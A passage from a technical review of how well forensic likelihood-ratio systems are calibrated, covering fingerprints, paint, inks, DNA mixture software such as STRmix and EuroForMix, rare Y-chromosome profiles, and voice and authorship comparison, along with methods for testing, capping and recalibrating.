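For fingerprints, Hannig and Iyer used the larger of two studies by Neumann and colleagues, published in 2012. The system in that study compares minutiae, the points where ridges end or fork. The area under the curve is 0.996 with only three minutiae and above 0.9999 with eight or more. When Hannig and Iyer pooled the comparisons for all numbers of minutiae, LRs from 1/100 to 10,000 were too favourable to a common source, so even a reported 1/50 should be smaller. Pooling leaves open whether the fault is the same for poor marks with three minutiae as for good ones with twelve.

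Empirical cross-entropy plots of the same data also showed that the paint, glass and fingerprint systems were miscalibrated, but not which LRs were wrong or by how much.

### A simulation with known answers

Hannig and Iyer checked the test on a simulated system with a single measured feature. The feature follows a gamma distribution (a skewed distribution of positive values) with a mean of 20 in same-source cases and 2 in different-source cases. One version of the system calculates LRs from these true distributions, so it is calibrated. The other fits normal distributions to the logarithms of the feature values, as is common in practice, although the logarithms are not quite normally distributed.

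They repeated the test many times with 100 same-source and 5,000 different-source values, and again with 100,000 of each. For the calibrated version, the simultaneous bounds included zero in every range in 96% of the small tests and 95% of the large ones, as they should. For the fitted version, the large tests always detected the miscalibration, while the small tests missed it 26% of the time. The small tests detected it mainly for LRs between 1 and 10. For LRs between 0.1 and 1, the pointwise bounds included zero in 91% of the small tests.

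In a test with 100,000 same-source and 100,000 different-source comparisons, the fitted LRs were too small by a factor of two to three, which Hannig and Iyer do not consider substantial. But their results for the fitted version stop at an LR of 10. A direct calculation from the two gamma distributions shows that about 90% of same-source comparisons have fitted LRs between 10 and the maximum of about 53, and that these LRs are too small by a factor of about 20.

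### Why the tails stay out of reach

The test gives no estimate where one of the two groups has no data, and for large LRs the group without data is almost always the different-source one. By the 1/k bound, a calibrated system returns an LR of a million or more at most once in a million different-source comparisons, so a test with a few thousand will normally contain no LR that large. A test of a system that overstates the evidence tenfold will normally contain none either.

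*Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices* (Mansfield and Wayman, 2002) explains the "rule of 3", which shows how much data a tester needs. If an error never occurs in N independent trials, one can be 95% confident that its true rate is at most about 3/N. If every same-source LR in a test exceeds some high value and none of 780 different-source LRs does, the true rate for different sources could still be 3/780. The test therefore supports an LR of only about 260 for such an output, whether the system reports a thousand or a billion.

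The speaker-recognition researcher George Doddington proposed the "rule of 30" for estimating an error rate rather than bounding it. Under this rule, a tester needs at least 30 errors to be 90% confident that the true error rate is within 30% of the observed one. A count of 30 errors varies by about its square root, 5.5, and 90% confidence allows for 1.64 times this, or 9 errors in either direction. A margin of 50% requires only 11 errors, while a margin of 10% requires 260 errors.

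For LRs of a million or more, a calibrated system needs at least 30 million different-source comparisons to produce 30 errors.

Severe overstatement is much easier to detect. The 36 cars form only 630 different-source pairs. If the paint system were calibrated, the expected number of these pairs with an LR of 10,000 or more would be at most 0.063, so even one is suspicious. A small test can therefore show that a system's large LRs are badly wrong, but it cannot confirm that they are right.

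### Extrapolation and caps

Systems nevertheless report such values, because the statistical model extrapolates beyond the data. In the Gaussian example with mean scores of 3 and 6, a score of 9 gives an LR of about 730,000. A same-source pair scores at least that high about once in 740 comparisons. Under the model, a different-source pair would do so once in a billion comparisons, but nobody has checked that rate.

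Suppose one different-source pair in 1,000 is as similar as a same-source pair, perhaps because both items came from the same production batch. The LR then cannot exceed 1,000, and the correct value for a score of 9 is about 999 instead of 730,000. A test with 780 independent different-source pairs has a 46% chance of containing no such pair.

Flexible models have the same weakness. *A score based likelihood ratio framework for deepfake image identification* reports that most LRs from its model lay between 1/1,000 and 1,000, but a few lay between 1,000 and 10 billion. It attributes these larger values to kernel density estimation, which draws a smooth curve through the observed scores and so assigns some probability to regions with hardly any scores.

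One remedy is to cap the reported LR. In the simple form Klomp describes, the LR may not exceed the number of different-source comparisons or fall below one divided by the number of same-source comparisons. With the ink data, the cap would be 780 in favour of a common source but only 40 in favour of different sources. The cap would therefore limit evidence in a suspect's favour more than evidence against the suspect.

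Vergeer and colleagues proposed a more careful version in 2016, the empirical lower and upper bounds. It asks at which decision thresholds the LRs would still be useful if the test had contained one more serious error. The Netherlands Forensic Institute's *lir.algorithms.bayeserror module* contains the calculation. For a threshold θ above 1, it adds one imaginary different-source comparison with an LR of exactly θ, and then computes

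P_miss + θ × P_fa.

This ratio is the error rate of someone who accepts H1 when the LR is at least θ, divided by the error rate of someone who ignores the evidence. The upper bound is the largest θ for which the ratio stays below 1.

If no real different-source LR reaches θ, the imaginary one makes P_fa equal to 1/(N + 1), where N is the number of different-source comparisons. So θ must be less than (N + 1) times the share of same-source LRs that reach it. With 780 different-source comparisons and a share of 60%, the cap is about 470. The rule of 3 is stricter because it allows for three unseen errors instead of one, which would lower the cap to about 160.

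A cap does not calibrate the LRs below it. The highest possible cap for the paint system is 631, which is still more than 50 times the largest value that the bounds allow for a reported LR of 12,000. A cap also discards information when the large LRs are correct, because a comparison with a correct LR of a million gets the same value as one with a correct LR of a thousand.

In *Avoiding overstating the strength of forensic evidence*, Morrison and Poh (2018) tested these bounds alongside two other ways of moving LRs towards 1 when data are scarce. One is a Bayesian procedure that uses uninformative priors and averages over the parameter values consistent with the data. The other adds a penalty to logistic regression. Both methods make the LR grow more slowly as the score rises rather than capping it, but their results in the tails still depend on the model.

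### Forty inks, 780 pairs

The calculations above assume that all comparisons are independent, as does the theorem that justifies Hannig and Iyer's bounds. Most forensic tests violate this assumption. For example, comparing each of 40 inks with the other 39 yields 40 × 39/2 = 780 different-source pairs. If one ink resembles several others, it produces several misleading LRs at once.

Sharing items in this way does not bias the estimated discrepancy, but it makes the estimate less certain than the number of pairs suggests. Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, studied the problem for face recognition, and their results also apply to other comparisons of pairs. With G items and one comparison for each pair, the variance of the observed rate of false matches is

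(V + 2(G − 2) × C) / (G(G − 1)/2).

V is the variance of the outcome for one pair, and C is the covariance between two pairs that share an item. If C is zero, this is the usual formula for independent data. But each pair shares an item with 2(G − 2) others, which is 76 for the inks, so even a weak correlation can greatly increase the variance. With a correlation of 0.05, the variance is 4.8 times what it would be for independent pairs, and the 780 pairs are equivalent to about 160 independent ones. Doubling the number of inks to 80 would quadruple the number of pairs, but they would be equivalent to only about 360 independent ones.

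Mansfield and Wayman therefore advise testers to recruit as many people as they can before collecting more samples from each. They also note that comparing everyone with everyone is still better than using each person only once, which would leave 20 independent pairs from 40 people.

Hannig and Iyer's bounds are therefore probably too narrow for data like these. They could not have seen this in their simulation, because they drew every LR independently. Wider bounds would hardly change the result for the paint system, whose error is so large, but they might well include zero in the few ranges where the ink system narrowly fails. Dependence also makes the rule of 30 less reliable. Brümmer and de Villiers found that the rule worked well in practice for speaker recognition, but they created many of the comparisons needed to reach 30 false alarms by pairing the same speakers in new ways. In a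 footnote, they ask whether different scores of one speaker are independent.

The usual remedy is the bootstrap, which draws many new datasets at random from the original one and observes how much the result varies. Drawing individual pairs would ignore the dependence, so the procedure has to draw items. Fogliato and colleagues compared several ways of doing this:

- The subsets bootstrap draws 40 inks with replacement and includes every pair involving each drawn ink. The partners in these pairs stay the same from one draw to the next, so the results vary too little. With many items, the variance is only about a quarter of what it should be, and the confidence interval is half as wide.
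- The two-level bootstrap then also resamples the comparisons for each drawn ink. It too gives intervals for false matches that are too narrow.
- The vertex bootstrap draws 40 inks and uses only the pairs among them. If it draws an ink twice, it replaces the comparison of that ink with itself by the average result.
- The double-or-nothing bootstrap gives each ink a weight of 0 or 2 at random and weights each pair by the product of its two weights.

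In simulations with 50 people and five images of each, the vertex and double-or-nothing methods gave intervals of about the right width, as long as errors were not too rare. Resampling is still common in speaker recognition. In *Statistical Analysis for Speaker Recognition Evaluation With Data Dependence*, Wu and Kacker (2024) use a two-layer bootstrap because evaluations reuse the same subjects so often.

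Fogliato and colleagues studied error rates at a fixed threshold. Like those error rates, L and R are averages over comparisons, so a tester could resample the inks with the vertex bootstrap, recalculate the discrepancy for each resample, and calculate confidence bounds from the spread of the results.

Resampling would not help in the tails. If no different-source LR in the test exceeds 1,000, none will in any resampled dataset either, so the estimated rate will always be zero. For rare errors, Fogliato and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions that still gives a positive upper limit when there are no errors. Instead of the actual number of pairs, they use an estimate of the equivalent number of independent pairs, which they never set below half the number of items. For 40 inks without a single error, that minimum is 20, and the upper limit of the 95%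 interval is 16%. If all 780 pairs were counted as independent, it would be 0.5%. The 16% limit is very cautious, because the 780 pairs contain more information than 20 independent pairs would, but we cannot measure how much more from a test without errors.

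## DNA mixture software: very large and very small ratios

DNA software often reports LRs above a billion, which are too large for a test with a few thousand comparisons to check directly. A forensic laboratory examines about 20 places in the genome, called loci, where a short sequence repeats a different number of times in different people. Each person has two variants, or alleles, at a locus. An instrument shows the alleles as peaks, and a taller peak means more DNA. If several people have touched an object, their peaks overlap. Copying the DNA for analysis also creates small false peaks, called stutter, usually one repeat away from a real one. The alleles of someone who left little DNA may not appear at all.

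Probabilistic genotyping software turns such a profile into an LR. For a two-person mixture, H1 is normally that the suspect and one unknown person contributed, and H2 is that two unknown people did. The program goes through the genotypes that the contributors might have, and calculates how well each combination explains the peaks and how common it is in the population. Suppose the peaks at one locus leave two possible genotypes for the minor contributor: 14,16 with a weight of 0.8, and 14,14 with a weight of 0.2. If 2% of people have the first genotype and 1% the second, a suspect with 14,16 gets an LR of

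0.8 / (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.01) = 44.

A suspect with genotype 14,14 has an LR of 11 at this locus, and a suspect with any other genotype has an LR of 0. The program then multiplies the LRs across loci, so an LR of 20 at each of 21 loci gives an overall LR of about 2 × 10²⁷.

Two programs can disagree because they model the peaks differently. STRmix, a commercial program, starts with prior distributions for unknown quantities, such as each person's share of the DNA, and averages over their plausible values. EuroForMix, which is open source, and DNAStatistX use maximum likelihood, which means they look for the single set of values that fits best (*A Review of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems*). *A diagnosis of the primary difference between EuroForMix and STRmix™* (Buckleton, Susik and colleagues, 2023) lists further differences. For example, STRmix allows for some loci being copied more efficiently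 than others, while EuroForMix assumes that all loci are copied equally efficiently after it has allowed for degraded DNA.

### Average LRs for people who did not contribute

Taylor, Buckleton and Evett (2015), in *Testing likelihood ratios produced from complex DNA profiles*, compared nine profiles of varying quality and complexity with people who had not contributed to them. They looked at how often a non-contributor's LR was at least as high as a known contributor's. The 1/k bound already limits this rate, so they considered the average LR for non-contributors a better test. That average should be close to 1. Their results agreed with the theory.

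The average LR for non-contributors depends on rare, enormous values, as it does for simulated Gaussian systems. With DNA mixture software, the test can reveal mistakes in the calculation but not a poor model of the peaks, because the average is 1 for any set of weights if testers simulate non-contributors from the same allele frequencies that the program uses. In the one-locus example, a random person has a 2% chance of an LR of 44 and a 1% chance of an LR of 11, so the average is 1. If the program had wrongly given both genotypes a weight of 0.5, each would have an LR of 33, and the average would still be 1.

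For large LRs, even this test needs a technique called importance sampling. The teaching slides *False donors and Importance sampling* point out that testing an LR of x takes at least x false donors. Suppose that one genotype in a billion fits a profile, and that a person who has it gets an LR of a billion. A simulation of a million people will almost certainly include nobody with this genotype, so the average LR will be 0. Importance sampling gives the genotype to, say, half of the simulated people and then multiplies each of their LRs by two billionths, which brings the average to the expected 1. But this correction assumes that the genotype occurs once in a billion people, so the simulation cannot be used to check that figure.

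*Importance sampling allows H-d true tests of highly discriminating DNA profiles* reports that some people did not accept the average as a standard for approving software when the International Society for Forensic Genetics was discussing its validation guidelines. They argued that experiments had not yet tested the prediction enough.

### Tests on mixtures from known donors

Laboratory mixtures from known donors can expose a poor peak model. Bright, Dukes and colleagues (2019) ran STRmix on mixtures they had prepared with a commercial DNA kit, in *Applying calibration to LRs produced by a DNA interpretation software*. They combined each LR with the test's prior odds to get a posterior probability, and these probabilities approximately matched the observed rate of true donors. Bright, Taylor and Buckleton are developers of STRmix, so tests by outsiders are especially useful.

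Outsiders can now use PROVEDIt, a public dataset that Alfonse, Garrett and colleagues describe in *A large-scale dataset of single and mixed-source short tandem repeat profiles*. It contains more than 25,000 profiles, each from one to five known people, produced under 144 laboratory conditions. The mixtures range from equal shares to 99 parts of one person's DNA to one part of another's. The researchers deliberately damaged the DNA or inhibited the copying reaction in about 70% of the samples. But all the mixtures come from only 37 combinations of genotypes, so a test with many profiles contains far fewer independent comparisons than it seems to.

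Hannig and colleagues at NIST applied their confidence-bound test to two unnamed programs, using two- and three-person PROVEDIt mixtures. Program A increasingly overstated the evidence as its LRs rose above 1. Program B seemed to overstate it by a little less than a factor of 10. Because very few non-contributors had high LRs, the team extended the upper tail with a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard formula for values beyond a high threshold. The estimates in that region therefore depend on the formula, and the team concluded that they could not tell from the data whether large LRs were calibrated.

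### STRmix and EuroForMix on the same mixtures

A later NIST study named the programs. Riman, Iyer and Vallone (2021), in *Examining performance and likelihood ratios for two likelihood ratio systems*, ran STRmix and EuroForMix on 154 two-person, 147 three-person and 127 four-person PROVEDIt mixtures. They compared every mixture with each of its contributors and with an equal number of real people who had not contributed, and told both programs the true number of contributors. These are the numbers of comparisons with misleading LRs:

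| People in mixture | Comparisons of each kind | Contributors with LR below 1: STRmix | EuroForMix | Non-contributors with LR above 1: STRmix | EuroForMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 308 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 441 | 12 | 3 | 2 | 41 |
| 4 | 508 | 10 | 2 | 14 | 162 |

EuroForMix gave nearly a third of the non-contributors to four-person mixtures an LR above 1, but most of these LRs were small. The highest LR for any non-contributor was 167 with EuroForMix and 587 with STRmix. The programs distinguished contributors from non-contributors about equally well, with no statistically significant difference in the area under the ROC curve for any number of contributors.

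However, STRmix and EuroForMix often disagreed about individual comparisons. For 7.3% of the contributors to two-person mixtures, STRmix's LR was at least 1,000 times EuroForMix's, and for 2.5%, EuroForMix's was at least 1,000 times STRmix's. Riman and colleagues also translated the LRs into the verbal scale that US laboratories use, which runs from "uninformative" to "very strong". The programs agreed on the category 87% of the time for contributors to four-person mixtures, but only 8% of the time for non-contributors.

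Much of the disagreement about contributors came from single peaks. In one two-person mixture, STRmix gave the minor contributor an LR of 10^27.4 and EuroForMix gave 10^21.9. The study's version of EuroForMix did not model stutter one repeat above a real allele, and it treated one such stutter peak as an allele. When Riman and colleagues deleted the peak, EuroForMix's LR rose to 10^26.1. In another mixture, the minor contributor had left only 15 picograms of degraded DNA and one of his alleles was missing. EuroForMix gave him an LR of about 200 billion, and STRmix gave about 4,000.

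The most serious errors were two LRs of zero that STRmix gave to true contributors. A calibrated system never does this, because an LR of zero means that the findings are impossible under H1. Nearly all the loci favoured H1, but one locus in each profile had an LR of zero, which made the product zero. With ten times as many steps in STRmix's random search, the LRs became 10^24.8 and 10^19.6. In one mixture, the zero occurred at a locus where Alfonse and colleagues had already noticed that one donor repeatedly produced an unusually weak peak. Buckleton and colleagues blame a mutation that interferes with copying, and say that a longer search does not correct the model for it. In casework, an analyst would be expected to investigate such a result before reporting it.

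Buckleton and colleagues also criticize the study's input peaks, which Riman and colleagues had deliberately kept the same for both programs. The software that cleaned the profiles had removed some stutter peaks that both programs' models predict, but left other stutter that EuroForMix could not model. These faults explain some of the extreme disagreements, but Buckleton and colleagues say they do not explain why EuroForMix gives so many non-contributors LRs near 1.

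### Fitting the parameters twice

Buckleton and colleagues attribute this pattern to the way EuroForMix fits its parameters. The software finds the best-fitting values twice, once assuming that the suspect contributed (H1) and once assuming that he did not (H2). If he did not contribute, the first search can still adjust the shares of DNA and the variability of the peaks to make his presence fit the data better. In some comparisons with non-contributors, the fitted variability was up to 3.3 times as large under H1 as under H2.

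An example of the effect is a locus with a peak of height 1,000 for allele A and one of 1,100 for allele B. The suspect has two copies of B. Under H1, he and an unknown person with both alleles contributed, and under H2, only the unknown person did. The maximum likelihood estimate of the suspect's contribution is just enough DNA to explain the slightly taller B peak, and the LR is 1.04. Averaging over all amounts up to 30,000 units instead gives an LR of 0.0088, because most of those amounts would make the B peak far too tall. However, the averaged LR depends on the prior, and lowering the limit to 15,000 units would double it.

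The explanation comes from a 2021 book by Meester and Slooten, and a short argument shows why the effect goes in only one direction. If EuroForMix used the values fitted under H2 for both calculations, the LRs of random non-contributors would average 1, as in the one-locus example with fixed weights. Fitting again under H1 can only raise the numerator, so the average LR for non-contributors is at least 1 for every profile, and usually higher.

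In an extreme case, the designers of a 2013 NIST exercise mixed equal amounts of DNA from four people who shared so many alleles that the profile looked like a three-person mixture. They also invented a non-contributor by combining alleles from the real donors. EuroForMix gave this person an LR above a million, while STRmix gave about one in 1.7 billion. EuroForMix fitted three nearly equal shares of DNA when the invented person was included, but shares of 68%, 32% and practically zero when he was not. In a further test of 10,000 false donors constructed from the real donors' alleles, 99.98% had LRs above 1 with EuroForMix and 41% with STRmix. These false donors resemble the mixture far more than random strangers do, so the rates do not measure calibration for the unrelated people whom H2 assumes.

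Buckleton and colleagues provide better evidence on calibration from 338 comparisons with true donors and 31,912 with non-donors. Dividing the share of true donors in each range by the share of non-donors gives the LR that the data support:

| Reported LR | STRmix: donors / non-donors | LR supported | EuroForMix: donors / non-donors | LR supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1 | 2 / 324 | 0.58 | 1 / 5,714 | 0.017 |
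| 1 to 10 | 4 / 82 | 4.6 | 3 / 2,073 | 0.14 |
| 10 to 100 | 2 / 18 | 10 | 3 / 151 | 1.9 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4 / 2 | 190 | 5 / 27 | 17 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 12 / 3 | 380 | 3 / 3 | 94 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 11 / 2 | 520 | 16 / 9 | 170 |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 9 / 4 | 210 | 12 / 3 | 380 |

When EuroForMix gives an LR between 1 and 10, the actual LR is estimated at 0.14, which is evidence against the suspect. This estimate is based on only three donors, but even allowing for chance, the actual LR is unlikely to be above 0.4. STRmix's LRs look about right up to 1,000.

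Both programs seem to overstate the evidence when the LR is above 1,000. Given how many true donors had STRmix LRs between 1,000 and a million, a calibrated program would be expected to give at most 1.2 non-donors an LR in that range, but STRmix did so for nine. Buckleton and colleagues consider the counts too small to judge calibration there. Nine would still be a large excess if the comparisons were independent, but each mixture appears in roughly 200 or more of them, so one or two difficult mixtures could have produced most of the nine. These few cases also raise STRmix's average LR for non-donors to at least 13.

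EuroForMix's flexibility helps it avoid false exclusions. The program wrongly gave an LR below 1 to only 6 of the 1,257 contributors in the NIST study, compared with 26 for STRmix, and Buckleton and colleagues accept that the flexibility offers some protection against false exclusions when the input contains errors. Since the programs discriminate about equally well, recalibration could probably correct much of EuroForMix's fault near LR = 1.

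### Should laboratories report low LRs?

Many laboratories do not report low LRs as evidence. German guidelines from 2023 advise calling any LR below a million inconclusive, partly because four programs had given LRs that differed by four orders of magnitude for the same samples. The Netherlands Forensic Institute, which uses DNAStatistX, does not report LRs below 10,000 because lower LRs may depend more on the model and its parameters. Many US laboratories treat everything between 1/1,000 and 1,000 as inconclusive.

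*Are low LRs reliable?* (2020) argues that the size of an LR does not by itself determine whether it is reliable. It requires the LRs of non-donors to respect the 1/k bound, which is a lenient test. In the data above, 0.6% of non-donors had EuroForMix LRs above 10, and 0.13% had LRs above 100. Both rates are well within the bound, even though the LRs between 1 and 100 were much too high. At 10,000, the bound allows about three non-donors, but STRmix had six and EuroForMix had 12.

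These results give little support for a high reporting threshold. For STRmix, a threshold of a million would withhold the LRs that testers can check, which appear well calibrated, and allow only those that nobody can check. For EuroForMix, a threshold would keep the inflated LRs near 1 out of court, but recalibration would do so while discarding less information. Buckleton and colleagues add that not reporting low LRs can harm people who are falsely implicated, because a weak result may be evidence in their favour.

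### Profiles that are missing from the database

If a profile matches the suspect but does not appear in the laboratory's reference database, its observed frequency is zero, and an LR calculated as one divided by that frequency is infinite. This "rare-type problem" is common with Y-chromosome profiles, which laboratories use to pick out a man's DNA in a sample that is mostly a woman's. A man normally inherits his Y profile from his father as a block, so a program cannot multiply the frequencies at separate loci as if they were independent.

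*A Decision-Theoretic Framework for Comparing Likelihood Ratio Methods* compares nine solutions, which use different amounts of the information in the database:

- Count-based methods use only the number of profiles in the database, n. One adds the crime-scene profile to the database and gives an LR of n + 1. A Bayesian version gives (n + 3)/2.
- Spectrum-based methods also use how many profiles occur once, twice and so on. If many occur only once, there are probably many more that the database has missed, and each is likely to be rare. Brenner's method gives (n + 1)²/(n − n₁), where n₁ is the number that occur once. The generalised Good method gives n × n₁/(2n₂), where n₂ is the number that occur twice.
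- Allele-frequency methods model the number of repeats at each locus, and so give different LRs to different unseen profiles.

For a database of 10,000 men in which 2,000 profiles occur once and 600 occur twice, the four formulas give LRs of about 10,000, 5,000, 12,500 and 16,700.

The researchers simulated nine populations with between 15,000 and 1.5 million living men, and sampled databases of 1,000 to 100,000 profiles from them. They generated cases in which the crime-scene profile was missing from the database, and scored the methods with the logarithmic rule. The methods would have scored almost equally well with perfect calibration, so the differences came mainly from miscalibration. The spectrum-based methods did best and the allele-frequency methods worst. The researchers suggest that the allele-frequency methods assign probability to many combinations of alleles that no man in the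 population has, which makes the real profiles seem too rare and their LRs too large.

Among cases with a match, however, the allele-frequency methods were best at separating true matches from chance ones. A chance match is more likely for a relatively common profile, and only these methods' results depend much on which profile matched. They may therefore be the most promising to recalibrate.

Every method gave every chance match an LR above 100. A well-calibrated method can also produce such LRs, which the paper calls strongly misleading. If a profile occurs in one man in 5,000, the correct LR for a match is 5,000, even when the match is due to chance. That LR does not overstate the evidence, because such chance matches are rare.

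Mixture software has a milder form of the problem when a single allele is missing from the database. EuroForMix assigns the allele a frequency of 5/(2N), where N is the number of people in the database, while STRmix uses a Bayesian estimate. In one comparison, the choice between these rules typically changed the LR of a true contributor with rare alleles by a factor of about 1.7 or 2.8.

### LRs in the billions

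Almost every complete profile from the non-sex chromosomes is also missing from the database, and an LR in the billions comes from multiplying the ratios for individual loci. No collection of real non-contributors is large enough to check such a value. The developers of STRmix rely on tests at lower LRs, simulations with importance sampling, and agreement with other programs. For example, STRmix, EuroForMix and a third program all gave an LR of about 10²⁰ for one contributor in the 2013 NIST exercise. But all three programs multiply over loci, so their agreement does not test whether the multiplication is right.

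In a 2021 draft of its review of the field, NIST said that there was too little public data to assess reliability independently, and that courts would benefit from comparing LRs from several systems. A Wisconsin judge who refused to admit STRmix evidence also criticized the lack of such comparisons. STRmix's developers have since published more data, but Buckleton and colleagues reply that a comparison cannot show which of two programs is right, and that only calibration can. *DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Butler, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), the final version of the NIST review, lists 20 published comparisons of programs.

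A large error in a very large LR may make no difference to a verdict. Riman and colleagues note that a discrepancy between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ probably matters less than one between 10 and 10,000. With prior odds of 1 to a million, even an LR of 10¹⁵ gives posterior odds of a billion to 1. These odds hold only if no error outside the model is more likely than a chance match. If one sample in 100,000 is switched with the suspect's by mistake, the LR for the reported match cannot be much above 100,000, and the same prior odds give a posterior probability of only about 9%.

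The population model can also fit some groups worse than others. Flores, Ly and colleagues (2023), in *Decreased Accuracy of Forensic DNA Mixture Analysis*, studied 244 human groups and found more false inclusions in groups with lower genetic diversity and in mixtures with more contributors. A program could therefore be calibrated on average but overstate the evidence against members of a particular group.

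Very small LRs are just as hard to check, because they require many comparisons with true contributors. In a federal drug case in California, the program TrueAllele gave an LR of about one millionth for a mixture, while STRmix gave about one tenth. William Thompson, an expert for the prosecution, used the discrepancy to criticize TrueAllele. Its developer, Cybergenetics, replied that both programs were right, because STRmix had used only about 10% of the data. Two calibrated systems can disagree when one has more information. But a calibrated program gives an LR of one millionth or less to at most one true contributor in a million. The NIST study of STRmix and EuroForMix had only 1,257 comparisons with true contributors, too few to confirm that LRs this small are calibrated.

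## Voice and authorship casework: whether the test data fit the case

Whether a system is calibrated depends on the population and conditions it is used on. The same program can be calibrated for studio recordings and badly miscalibrated for recordings from a moving car. A laboratory can therefore have plenty of test comparisons and still learn little about the case at hand if the test data don't resemble it.

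In the earlier Gaussian example, different-source scores had a mean of 3, same-source scores had a mean of 6, and a score of 6 gave an LR of about 90. Suppose those scores came from speakers with many different accents, but everyone who could have made the disputed recording has the same accent. Different speakers then sound more alike, and their scores average 4.5 instead of 3. If nothing else changes, a score of 6 is only about three times as probable for the same speaker as for different speakers, but the system still reports an LR of 90. Its Cllr rises from 0.24 in the test to about 1.13 for these speakers, so a user with even prior odds would do better to ignore its LRs.

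### Examples from casework

Morrison describes a case in which the speakers had West Yorkshire accents and the disputed recordings were made covertly in a car, with engine and traffic noise. The practitioner adjusted the system's output using high-quality recordings of people with standard southern British accents. The practitioner had only one recording of each person, and so made same-speaker pairs from different parts of the same recording. Such parts share a microphone, a room and a day, and probably resemble each other more than recordings from separate occasions do.

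In another case, the disputed recording was a mobile phone call made with the speaker far from the phone, and the known recording was a landline call from a very reverberant place. The system had been trained on high-quality audio and had no recalibration stage that could have corrected for these conditions.

Morrison's third example is a recalibration model that shifts all scores until 10% of different-source comparisons have an LR above 1. This may suit investigators who accept a 10% false-alarm rate, but it miscalibrates the LRs by design. For a calibrated Gaussian system, the shift would roughly double every LR if the equal error rate were 6.7%, and multiply every LR by about 440 if it were 0.6%.

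### Why no metric reveals a bad choice of data

Laboratories usually collect one dataset and split it into a part for recalibration and a part for testing, so if the dataset does not fit the case, neither part does. In the example with the shared accent, a tester who took both parts from the mixed-accent speakers would get good values for Cllr, Cllr-cal and devPAV, and more data of the same kind would only make those values more convincing. These metrics compare the LRs with the truth for the pairs in the test, and none of those pairs resembles the case. Morrison therefore calls the choice of data "pre-empirical", meaning that the practitioner has to justify it by argument rather than by test results.

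*Consensus on validation of forensic voice comparison* (Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues, 2021) recommends that the practitioner first state which population the hypotheses refer to and what the recording conditions were. In each test pair, one recording should reflect the conditions of the disputed recording and the other those of the known recording. Measuring mismatches, such as differences in background noise, bandwidth or the amount of speech, can help the practitioner judge whether the test data are close enough to the case.

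That judgement is still subjective, and the consensus asks practitioners to tell the court so. They should also describe the data in enough detail for a second practitioner to review the decision. A subjective decision about data, made early in the process, is less open to bias than a subjective conclusion about the voices. A laboratory may rely on an earlier test under similar conditions or run a new one for the case. If it can do neither, it should not compare the recordings.

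Suitable data can be even harder to find for disputed texts. Barlow, Nini and Manino (2026), in *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification*, point out that texts comparable to a threat may be rare or inaccessible, and that nobody has clearly defined how similar the texts must be. The analyst must also decide how to form the different-author pairs. They can pair the disputed text with texts by other people, pair the known author's text with texts by other people, or use only authors unconnected with the case. These choices can produce systematically different LRs.

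### How laboratories recalibrate

Most systems for comparing voices or texts work in two stages. A complex model turns each pair into a score, and a simple model turns the score into an LR. Morrison (2013) explains in *Tutorial on logistic-regression calibration and fusion* that a higher score means more support for a common source, but its size has no meaning as an LR. The score should reflect both how similar the two items are and how typical their shared features are in the population. For example, two recordings that share a common accent are weaker evidence than two that share a rare one.

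The second stage has one input and few parameters, so a moderate number of comparisons is enough to fit it. The usual method is logistic regression, which fits the line

ln(posterior odds) = A + B × score

to comparisons of known origin. It chooses A and B to make the known answers as probable as possible. The fitted odds depend on the mix of pairs in the data, so the analyst has to subtract the logarithm of that mix:

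ln LR = A − ln(number of same-source pairs / number of different-source pairs) + B × score.

Suppose there are 50 speakers, with 50 same-source and 1,225 different-source pairs. The prior odds are 1 to 24.5, and their natural logarithm is −3.2. If the regression gives A = −16.7 and B = 3, subtracting −3.2 from A gives ln LR = −13.5 + 3 × score, which is the correct line for the Gaussian example. Without this subtraction, every LR would be 24.5 times too small. *Forensic Activity Classification Using Digital Traces from iPhones* also takes the prior odds from the counts in its training data.

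The analyst can instead give the two kinds of pair equal total weight when fitting the line, which removes the need for a correction. The regression then minimises a quantity that Brümmer and de Villiers describe as very similar to Cllr.

If the scores are uncalibrated log LRs, A and B are easy to interpret. When every LR is 100 times too large, A is about −4.6, which divides the LRs by 100. When every log LR is twice as large as it should be, B is about 0.5.

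Training the first stage, recalibrating and testing should each use different speakers. The people in a case will normally be new to the system, so testing it on speakers it has learned from makes it look better than it is.

With few speakers, a laboratory can use cross-validation instead of fixed groups. To test speaker A against speaker B, it recalibrates on all the pairs that involve neither of them. With 50 speakers, this leaves 48 same-source and 1,128 different-source pairs. To test two recordings of speaker A, it leaves out only A, which leaves 49 and 1,176. The laboratory repeats this for all 1,275 pairs and then uses all of them to fit the model for the case itself.

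### Scarce data and curved relationships

Strict matching to the case may leave recordings of only a few speakers. *Bayesian calibration for forensic evidence reporting* (2014) considers what to do then. The usual "plug-in" approach estimates the means and variances of the scores and treats these estimates as if they were the true values. The Bayesian approach averages over all the values the parameters might have, giving more weight to those that fit the data better:

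LR = average of P(score | H1, parameters) / average of P(score | H2, parameters).

Suppose the estimated means are again 3 and 6, the standard deviations are 1, and the score in the case is 9. The plug-in LR is about 730,000, no matter how few speakers the estimates come from. With three recordings from each of three speakers, there are only 9 same-source and 27 different-source scores. The Bayesian LR, with an almost uninformative prior, is about 4,100, because high different-source scores may be more common than the estimates imply. With ten speakers, it is about 580,000. This rise is probably too steep, because the model treats all 405 different-source scores as independent, although they come from only ten people.

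The paper tested both approaches on scores from NIST's 2012 speaker-recognition evaluation, using older recordings to recalibrate. It drew 1,000 random sets of three speakers and 1,000 of ten, and measured the error rate of decisions over a wide range of priors. The Bayesian approach clearly did better with three speakers but lost most of its advantage with ten. Neither approach could correct for a slight shift in scores between the older and newer recordings.

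The paper argues against reporting a range of LRs when a practitioner has little data, because a court needs a single LR to update its prior odds. It adds that the average of the plug-in log LRs is generally not the right one. *Avoiding overstating the strength of forensic evidence* describes the underlying subjectivist view, on which a Bayesian LR is a state of belief and not an estimate of a true value.

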